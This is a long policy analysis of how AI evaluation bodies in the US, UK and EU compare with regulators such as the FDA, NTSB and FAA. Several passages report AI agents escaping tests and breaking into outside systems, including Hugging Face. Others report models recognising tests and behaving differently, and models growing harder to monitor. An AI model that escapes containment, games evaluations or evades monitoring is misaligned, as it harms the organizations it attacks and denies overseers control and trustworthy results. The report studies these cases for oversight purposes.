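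The bigger obstacle is that these cases protect speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model is speech. Cato worries about retaliation because people use these models to create expressive content, and a court might agree that banning a model for its political answers would be censorship. But the government's stated concern in June was cyberattacks, and restricting a product because it might help someone break into a computer network looks much more like ordinary regulation, even if officials do it badly.

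The decisions also concern pressure on an intermediary, such as a bookseller or an insurer, to harm somebody else. Officials, by contrast, approached Anthropic and OpenAI about the companies' own products. The later request to withhold models from AISI was closer in form, since it used companies to disadvantage a third party. But AISI is a foreign government body and would struggle to claim First Amendment protection. The center cannot use these cases to defend its own reports either, because a government may generally decide what its agencies publish.

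A developer would have a stronger case if it could show that officials had threatened it for what it said in public. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which led to several lawsuits, comes closer to this than the Fable order does. Even then, winning may take years. The NRA sued in 2018 and reached the Supreme Court six years later, but in 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from damages.

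Ordinary administrative law offers companies limited help. Courts usually review an agency's final decisions, and an informal request may not count as one. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the normal rules for challenging agencies. For a company about to list its shares, a few weeks' delay is usually less harmful than suing the people who will review its next model.

### Closer to the president

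In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed. In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that people at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement may be a looser version of the same plan.

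There is a good case for moving the center closer to the president. Its main problem in June was that the people who decided about Fable didn't have to listen to it. If its experts had been included on June 12, they could have checked whether older models could do what Amazon had made Fable do. If Anthropic is right that older models could, officials might have asked for a new classifier without shutting Fable down for 18 days. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could also bring the center more money. Developers might take its requests more seriously too, because they would know the White House supported them.

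Britain's experience gives this some support. AISI's staff work for a minister, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. According to Transformer, such connections are one reason AISI has more influence across its government than the center has in Washington. Testers can evidently work closely with politicians and still have a good technical reputation, at least if they can still publish.

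However, the center has already tried a version of this. According to the report that Reuters relayed, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months before October, or around April. If so, they were already involved when Cairncross and other officials stopped the center from publishing, and when the government acted on Fable without paying much attention to the center's tests. More formal access might still help, but access alone did not make the center influential in June.

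Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Officials might also use the findings against a company they disliked, as people already suspected in Anthropic's case. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid similar doubts about the board's motives. The center has no such protection, though some members of Congress want to give it a basis in law.

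Moving the center closer to the president would also make it riskier for developers to be candid. When OpenAI let the center attack ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it could expect a list of things to fix. If the testers report to the officials who decide whether a model stays on the market, the same list could become grounds for an order. Developers would probably still hand over their models, because refusing would look worse, and the center could even gain more access. But developers might volunteer less about the weaknesses they already knew of.

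The center also competes for the president's attention. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, reporting to him and to Wiles. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names the force's four leaders, who come from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department, and in November the center still had no permanent director to argue its case.

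## The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American testing bodies lack, but it has hardly used them. The Commission, the EU's executive, takes the formal decisions. By December 2026 the office had sent developers two rounds of formal questions, and the Commission had not fined any developer or restricted a model.

### What the Commission can order

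The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It now has four main powers over the companies that provide these models:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information to check whether a company is complying.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, and require the company to give it access, when that information is insufficient or when it is investigating a serious risk.
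- Article 93 lets it require a company to correct a failure or reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.

Fines are capped at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, so it doesn't first have to prove that a model is dangerous.

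The Commission still has less gatekeeping power than the FDA, because a developer can release a model in Europe without approval, and the Commission then has to justify removing it.

The heaviest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons or loss of human control. The EU presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Companies that provide such models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

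### The Code of Practice

The Commission had some influence over developers before it could fine them. On July 10, 2025, it published a Code of Practice that independent experts had drafted. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission promised signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Companies that do not sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

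OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that sign that chapter promise to set out how they assess and limit risks, to send the AI Office a report on each advanced model by the time they release it, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

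Most of the leading developers accepted these terms a year before the Commission could punish anyone. They acted in the shadow of hierarchy, though here the law already existed and only enforcement was still to come. Signing was probably also the easiest way to comply with the law, so it is weak evidence that they respected the AI Office.

The office spent that year in what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks about how companies assess and reduce risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach as very cooperative. But in March 2026 an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had shared it readily (Bertuzzi, 2026).

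The larger companies were slow to publish summaries of the content used to train their models, as the Act requires. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* made a similar criticism. Some of the delay was lawful, since companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. But a detailed summary can give copyright holders grounds to sue, so publishing one carries more legal risk for a developer than signing the Code. The Code and the talks seem to have worked best where they required little of companies.

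### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. One set asked the companies with the most advanced models about safety and security. According to an article on Mondaq, the other set asked about copyright and training data, and went to companies that had published no training-data summary and had not joined the informal talks.

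The copyright requests linked the voluntary stage to the formal one. As in the enforcement pyramid, a company that had ignored the talks now had to explain itself under a law backed by fines. Companies that cooperated also faced formal questions. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code, and both received the safety requests.

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman on August 26 as saying that companies had already been sent the requests. *AI Round-Up* (Mätzler and Wright, 2026) dates them to August 24. Mondaq's date of August 29 therefore cannot be right. It may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published that weekend and mentioned in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

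Sources also disagree on the number of companies. Mondaq says that more than 30 received the copyright set alone, but the Commission gave that figure for both sets together. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Her breakdown is more likely to be right than Mondaq's figure because it roughly matches the Commission's total.

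Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, whereas Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". The title matters because, under the Act's rules for some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and can be punished only if its reply misleads the Commission. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 provides for fines if a company ignores a request under Article 91. The Commission's explanation, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, lists requests for information among the formal powers it can use when talks are not enough. Virkkunen had also said that such requests would become "mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The companies therefore probably had to answer, despite the title.

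The safety questions covered how companies secure their models, including whether they run them in environments the models cannot break out of. They also covered whether companies use outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The office sent guidance with the questions on how an outside evaluation should be done, and Virkkunen stressed that evaluators need enough time. This guidance could become a source of conceptual power. If developers start to organise their tests around it because they expect the office to ask again, the office will have influenced how they test without ordering anything.

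### Questions about escaped agents

The Commission did not name any recipients at first. On October 9 Virkkunen said that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their AI agents had attacked other organizations during tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained access to the systems of three organizations after a mistake at a testing partner, Irregular, gave them a real internet connection.

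Both had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In September, a Commission spokesman had also said publicly that it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the office had sent them on Friday, November 6, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the office sent them in October, but Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she spoke on the record and gave a specific day.

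The office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents to the office, as the Act requires, but that the office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

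The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

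### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The escapes happened during tests, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no authority over them. The Act's usual duties also seem to support this view, since most of them concern models that a company sells or offers to the public. A developer could argue that an unreleased model isn't yet subject to these duties, whatever happened during testing.

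The Commission's best reply is Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from developing the models, as well as from releasing and using them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some duties clearly begin before release. For example, a company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

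Whether Article 55 covers the escapes depends on what "development" means there. The Commission's reading includes harm that happens while a company is still building and testing a model, which would cover the escapes. A defence lawyer could argue that the word covers only dangers that arise in development and cause harm after release, such as a hidden fault in training. The Commission's reading seems more natural, because an agent that breaks into another company's network causes the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But the exemption for testing is broadly worded, and a court could apply it literally.

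The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that exclusion may not apply here. The Act uses the phrase for a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, and nobody meant these agents to attack real organizations.

The facts of each case may matter as much as the wording. A developer would find the exemption harder to use if it was testing a model it already sold in Europe. The Commission would also have a stronger case if the attacks affected Europeans, because Article 55 concerns risks to the EU. Three civil-society groups claim in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that AI systems attacked European computer systems this year. The Commission asked where the EU was affected, which suggests it was still establishing the details.

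### Ireland's data protection authority

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is a cautionary example of a European regulator that has large powers and uses them slowly. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok run much of their European business from Ireland, so the DPC leads most EU privacy cases against them.

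Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) issued its first fine in a cross-border GDPR case in December 2020. Twitter had reported a data breach late and documented it badly, and the DPC fined it €450,000, well under 0.1% of its annual revenue. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The DPC disputed such criticism, but the European Parliament asked the European Commission to begin legal proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR.

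The fines then became much larger. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021 and its owner, Meta, a record €1.2 billion in May 2023. It had originally proposed no more than €50 million for WhatsApp and no fine in the Meta case, but a board of European privacy regulators overruled it both times. The fines showed that breaking EU privacy law could be expensive, but the DPC's critics could reasonably say that it had acted under pressure. In 2023 the DPC sued the board for telling it to investigate Meta further, and lost in 2025.

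Later cases did more for the DPC's own reputation. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other national regulator objected to either decision. But the criticism continued, as companies appealed most of the large fines, which delayed payment, and campaigners protested in 2025 when Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a DPC commissioner.

The DPC also had some informal influence over AI products. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot after the DPC said it had not received enough information about privacy. A year later Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts at the DPC's request. Google launched Bard within about a month, and Meta went ahead in 2025. Both delays came after the €1.2 billion fine, which may have made the DPC's requests harder to refuse, though both companies had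 other reasons to avoid a dispute over a new product.

The history of Ireland's Data Protection Commission suggests that large fines can make companies more careful fairly quickly, while suspicion about the regulator's motives lasts longer. The AI Office has no board of other regulators to overrule a timid decision. If the Commission is too lenient with a developer, nobody else can correct it under the AI Act, and the Commission will get all the blame.

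### The first case

The Commission's first decision against a developer will probably have an outsized effect on how other developers see it. Firms can revise their view of a regulator after a single fine, and there are no earlier decisions under the AI Act to weigh against it. Developers do know how the Commission enforces other laws. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its other services. But technical judgements about AI models are new to the Commission, and its skill at competition cases may not carry over.

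A weak decision, such as a fine that is small next to the cost of delaying a model, would show developers that they can safely ignore the AI Office. So would an investigation that lasted years while the company released several new models. The Twitter case was legally simple, but the small fine suggested that the DPC would settle for very little.

A defeat in court could be worse. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the Commission's fines, and its interpretation of the Act would apply to every developer. If it held that the Act does not cover testing before release, the Commission would need new legislation to act the next time an agent escaped during such testing. The Commission now has some influence over how developers run their tests, because cautious developers have to allow for the possibility that it is right about Article 55. A loss in court would end that influence.

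This makes the choice of a first case difficult. The Commission could start with a company that has published no training-data summary, since the duty is clear and the failure is easy to prove. Such a case would show that the Commission is willing to act, but it would provide little evidence of whether the AI Office understands dangerous models. Proceedings over the escaped agents would address the danger that the public worries about most, but they depend on a disputed reading of the law. The Commission could also fine a developer for giving incomplete answers to its questions about the escapes. Incomplete answers would be easier to prove than a failure of risk assessment, although the developer might reply that the Commission had no right to ask about testing.

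American politics adds to the risk. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to increase tensions. If the Commission opened a case and then dropped it under pressure from Washington, American developers would learn that their government could protect them. They would learn the same thing if the Commission never opened a case it had good evidence for, though fewer people would notice.

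### Starting with talks

The Commission calls its compliance talks a "first tool of choice". It said before August that it would continue the talks after its powers took effect, and use those powers where the talks fell short. This approach makes sense for an office with limited resources. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate for enforcement. The office is also still learning how these models behave, so it could easily order the wrong remedy.

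Developers are also likely to be more open in a technical meeting than in formal proceedings, where their lawyers would check every sentence. An engineer can explain why a test environment failed and hear what the office thinks of the fix, perhaps months before a formal decision would be possible. If a company offers in such talks to reduce a serious risk, the Act lets the Commission make the offer binding without first winning a case against the company. This could change how developers test their agents, though it would leave the dispute about Article 55 unresolved.

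The main weakness of talks is that they depend on the office being able to check what companies tell it. In their open letter, the groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to verify these declarations independently, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests they are right about verification, because good relations with the company did not reveal what it had left out.

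The Commission has begun to build other sources of information, including its own secure environments for testing models, which it is now setting up. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for developers' employees to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel could be especially useful for learning about incidents inside a company, which outside testers would not see.

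A patient regulator can also look reluctant to act. The DPC's leaders defended their early record partly by citing the value of engaging with companies, but critics could not tell whether that engagement achieved anything. The AI Office could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing what a developer has agreed to change and by when, without sensitive technical details.

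## Whether AI evaluation bodies can gain comparable standing

None of the three AI bodies yet has both a strong technical reputation and legal powers that it has used. The older agencies also started out weak, so this does not rule out the AI bodies gaining comparable standing later.

### Five conditions

In the seven cases, a body's standing seems to depend on five things:

- access to evidence that a company cannot withdraw when it dislikes a finding
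- control over its own publications
- a sanction, which may belong to another body
- a record that outsiders can check
- protection from politicians who want to dismiss its leaders or redirect its work.

The entries in the table are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Body | Access to evidence | Own publications | Sanction | Checkable record | Political protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
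| FDA | By law | Mostly | Its own veto | Partly: harm shows, delay doesn't | Weak |
| Pollution and workplace-safety agencies | By law | Depends on the administration | Their own fines, mostly small | Yes | Weak |
| FAA | By law, but it relied on Boeing | Mostly | Its own certificates and production limits | Partly: crashes show, missed faults don't | Weak |
| NTSB | By law | Yes | Other bodies' | Yes | In statute, but now in doubt |
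| AISI | By consent | Yes, so far | None | Partly: tests show, most fixes don't | None |
| American center | By consent | No model assessments since June 2026 | The administration's, which it doesn't control | Very little | None |
| AI Office | By law, barely used | Through the Commission | The Commission's | Not yet | Some |

The NTSB shows why a legal right to information is valuable, because it could exclude Boeing from the Alaska Airlines investigation and still subpoena the company's records. AISI is the best evidence that a body can manage without such a right, at least at first, because it built its reputation entirely on tests that developers agreed to. But the right is not enough without the expertise to use it, since the FAA had legal access and still did not understand the software on the 737 MAX.

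Control over publications matters most to a body that cannot impose sanctions. After the White House stopped the American center's reports, outsiders could no longer tell whether it was finding less than AISI or only publishing less. The FDA could manage with much less publicity because a lot of its influence came through forms and private requests, which companies paid attention to because they needed its approval.

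The strongest evidence that a sanction is necessary is that Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable but obeyed an order within hours. However, the NTSB says its investigations brought about hundreds of improvements in 2025 without a formal recommendation, and OpenAI quickly repaired the flaws that the American center found in ChatGPT Agent. Those changes were mostly cheap, so a sanction seems necessary when the change would be expensive for the company.

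The FAA's experience shows how an agency can lose trust when outsiders can't check its record. Foreign authorities trusted its certificates without knowing how much of the work Boeing had done, and their trust collapsed when they found out. The FDA's early history suggests that an agency can become powerful without a record that outsiders can check, since it won its laws of 1938 and 1962 partly through skilful publicity.

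Political protection is the hardest condition to judge. The American center lost its director after four days and its freedom to publish about two months later, so it would clearly have benefited from protection. Yet AISI's staff work for a minister, and that minister's lobbying apparently helped AISI regain access to new models. The NTSB had statutory protection, but the president still dismissed two of its members.

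### An FDA for AI

Carpenter has also considered whether AI regulation could follow the FDA's path. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines "approval regulation" as a system in which a company must test a product before going further, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. Drug companies follow the FDA's rules about trials because they need the results to get approval. If this is right, developers will treat AISI's tests as optional, however good they are, until somebody makes a release depend on them.

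According to Carpenter and Ezell, officials in such a system have to know what the product is, who makes it, which harms to look for, and how to measure them. They also have to be able to tell whether a company ran the tests and catch anyone who sells the product without approval.

Drugs meet these requirements fairly well, but advanced AI meets them badly. A drug is the same molecule in every bottle, while customers can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when these changes make it a new product that needs its own approval. A drug that fails its trials does no harm in storage, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. Officials might therefore have to regulate development as well as release.

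The AI Now Institute, a research group concerned about the power of large technology companies, also studied the FDA as a model for AI. It calls control over market entry the FDA's "big stick". AI has only scattered equivalents, such as the security certification that cloud services need before they can hold federal data. Fines are a poor substitute because for the largest companies they can be "little more than a budget line".

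The two studies agree about how the FDA's power works, but Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful that requiring approval before release would work for AI. They think the biggest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of well-defined risks to test for. But they say these obstacles need not be permanent, and point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

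A pessimist could reply that AI evaluation bodies don't have a century to build their standing, and that several features of the industry prevent them from building it the way older regulators did. Some of these objections are stronger than others.

### Few developers

With only a handful of leading developers, each dealing directly with officials, general deterrence may be weaker than it was among paper mills.

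A small industry has advantages for a regulator, however. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may even depend on there being few enough firms to keep track of. They also note that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company wants to please the officials who will review its next drug. This should apply at least as strongly to AI developers, which replace their best models every few months. A body that could delay the next release would have influence over a developer almost constantly, without having to punish one developer to deter the others.

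This argument works only if the body, or someone behind it, can delay a release. A few very large companies can also fight back harder than many small ones, and the AI Now Institute describes their lobbying as increasingly assertive. Still, the small number of developers seems more a reason to use different methods than to expect failure. If training becomes cheaper and many small organizations start building or modifying powerful models, regulators may find their work harder than it is now.

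### Fast models and slow reputations

The 1962 law came more than 50 years after the FDA's founding. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in under six months, so a finding about one model may be out of date before anyone can judge whether it was right.

A reputation belongs mainly to an organization's people and methods. AISI built its reputation in less than three years, as frequent model releases gave it many chances to prove itself. Frequent releases also give an evaluator more chances to be wrong in public. AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would take over its Zero Energy network, though the mistake probably did it little harm because AISI reported the result itself.

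Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA depended on progress in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, much of which took place outside the agency. AI testers could win an influential audience before their methods are as reliable as the FDA's, and then lose it when those methods fail.

### Harm that never happened

Frances Kelsey became a heroine for keeping thalidomide off the US market because the drug had injured thousands of children in countries that allowed it. Without evidence of those injuries, she would have been known only as an official who delayed a popular sedative. An AI tester rarely gets such a comparison, because developers tend to release a model in many countries at once. If the tester persuades a developer to fix a dangerous flaw, nobody sees the attack that the fix prevented.

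Drug regulators also have much better data than AI evaluators. They know to look for liver damage, for example, and they see enough cases to estimate how likely it is. The worst harms that AI evaluators worry about have never happened, so nobody can calculate their frequency. Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible, and against adopting the strictest rules just because somebody can imagine a catastrophe.

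In some fields, the FDA approves most or all new drugs on the basis of a substitute measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. A test of an AI model's hacking skill is a similar substitute for evidence from real attacks. But researchers can later check whether the patients lived longer, whereas if a developer withholds a model after a tester's warning, the tester may never learn whether the warning was justified.

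Near misses can fill part of this gap, as they did when the NTSB argued for closing the helicopter route in Washington. The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 provide comparable evidence. But the FAA closed the route only after a fatal collision, and American safety agencies have usually gained power after disasters. This precedent is worrying because society might not recover from the worst AI disasters in time to learn from them.

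### What developers know and testers don't

Like AI developers, drug companies know more about their products than their regulator does. The law narrows the gap by requiring them to hand over their trial data, and officials follow the trials on roughly the same schedule as the companies. AI developers share less, and some of what a regulator would want to know may never have been written down.

Legal duties are less effective if nobody checks whether companies meet them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Close oversight can take a large staff. In bank supervision, for example, more than 60,000 examiners worked for American government agencies in 2022.

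AISI's record partly answers this objection. Its testers found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they had examined, although the developers knew far more about how those models worked. A tester doesn't need to know everything if it can find the few important things the company missed. But finding a way past a safeguard is different from discovering what a developer has left out of its account, and the FAA failed at the second.

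### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell note that training might lead models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. AISI has since observed models detecting signs that they were in a test.

Regulators have already dealt with products that perform differently when tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. AI testers could likewise observe how models behave in ordinary use, and they can study a model's internal workings for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. These methods are less mature than on-road emissions measurement.

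The possibility that a model recognises a test affects reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model that takes over a simulated company network has the skill to do so, whatever it believed about the simulation, but one that behaves perfectly may be safe or may have recognised the test. AI evaluation bodies can therefore earn trust for their warnings more easily than for a verdict that a model is safe. FDA approval is a verdict of safety, so the NTSB, which looks for faults, may be a more realistic example for them to follow.

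### Less deferential judges

A new American agency also can't count on the deference that courts used to give agencies. For decades, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In 2022, it had already required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance.

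AI laws will probably contain many unclear terms because the technology changes quickly. The AI Now Institute recommends that Congress expressly give any new AI agency the authority to interpret them. Even then, an agency would have less room than the FDA had to stretch its original powers and seek Congress's approval later. This obstacle is specific to the United States.

The objections about measurement and about models recognising when they are being tested are the hardest to answer, because a better law would not remove either. An AI body could still become influential, but these problems make it unlikely that its approval will soon mean as much as the FDA's did.

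### Private evaluators

Outside testers include private organizations as well as governments. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four private organizations and promised them "deep access" to its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, unfinished versions of models and conversations with the engineers responsible.

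| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models while OpenAI is training them |

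OpenAI had reasons to want outside approval. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, California had just sued it over this and other incidents, and the company had promised independent assessments in the White House accord it signed in September.

On the five conditions, these evaluators are almost the opposite of a government body. No president can dismiss METR's staff or stop its reports. But OpenAI selected the evaluators and decides what they see, and none of them can impose a sanction. Publication is also still uncertain. Goodfire plans to publish its findings, though ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for its work.

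Private evaluators could weaken public ones. A developer that can cite four respected assessors has less need for a favorable assessment from AISI, and legislators may see less reason to pay for government testing. Private testers can also make serious mistakes, as the testing company Irregular did when it gave Anthropic's agents a real internet connection.

Private testers can also strengthen public bodies. AISI said it would ask METR to review AISI's own July incident, which gave outsiders a better reason to believe the result. Private testers already use AISI's software, and with their deeper access they may find problems that a government team could then look for at other companies.

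Two older cases suggest that private evaluators are likely to reinforce a public body that can license them and check their work, but may end up replacing it if the developer alone chooses them. Hospital and university review boards were careful because the FDA could disqualify them, whereas some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA kept quiet about what they knew. OpenAI's arrangement is currently closer to the FAA's, although the evaluators are separate organizations with their own reputations to protect.

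### A permanent American center

Several bills in Congress would strengthen the American center. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give it a basis in law and rename it again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would also authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called the money "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it.

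Obernolte argues that the bill would provide continuity, and said it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A law would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would do less about the problems of 2026. Transformer reports that the bill would essentially let the center continue its current work with more stability, and would order a study of whether it needs more authority or should leave NIST. Developers could still refuse its tests, and a legal basis alone would not stop the White House from removing a director or holding back a report.

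The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, was more ambitious. It included $100 million a year for the center. According to Transformer, one section would move the center out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Licensing would give the center a sanction over the auditors, much as the FDA had over review boards. If the auditors had to publish their findings, outsiders would also have more evidence to check. The draft would not give the center a veto over models.

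*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. By mid-September, none of the bills the Science Committee approved had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped at that point for a combined vote in December. Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027, lapses.

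The rules on audits went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification, welcomed the bill because it would let the government revoke the license of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. But Fathom wanted officials to have more ways to make a developer close a gap before a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19, but the full text was still unpublished a week later. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

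Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, while Trump remains president. That may help the bills that demand more of developers, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Mandatory reviews and investigations

One bill would create something close to the FDA's premarket approval. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory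 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill is before two House committees.

The deadline resembles the one in the 1938 drug law, which Kelsey restarted each time she returned the thalidomide application. An AI reviewer would probably also need to be able to restart the deadline, or a developer could gain by answering questions slowly.

The bill would give the NSA, a secretive agency, access to evidence and the power to impose a sanction, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it used that power well. Josh Gottheimer, the bill's Democratic sponsor, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good reason to involve the NSA, though the civilian center could gain little standing from the NSA's role.

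House Republicans have proposed a body more like the NTSB. Their ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks involving AI, and recommend improvements. It could not regulate anyone, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Unlike the NTSB, the board would be part of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and might have to blame CISA for missing a warning. Congress made the NTSB independent to avoid that kind of conflict of interest.

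### Outside assessors and state audits

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists recommended that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the classified standards for AI models. This would need no new law, and the centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models.

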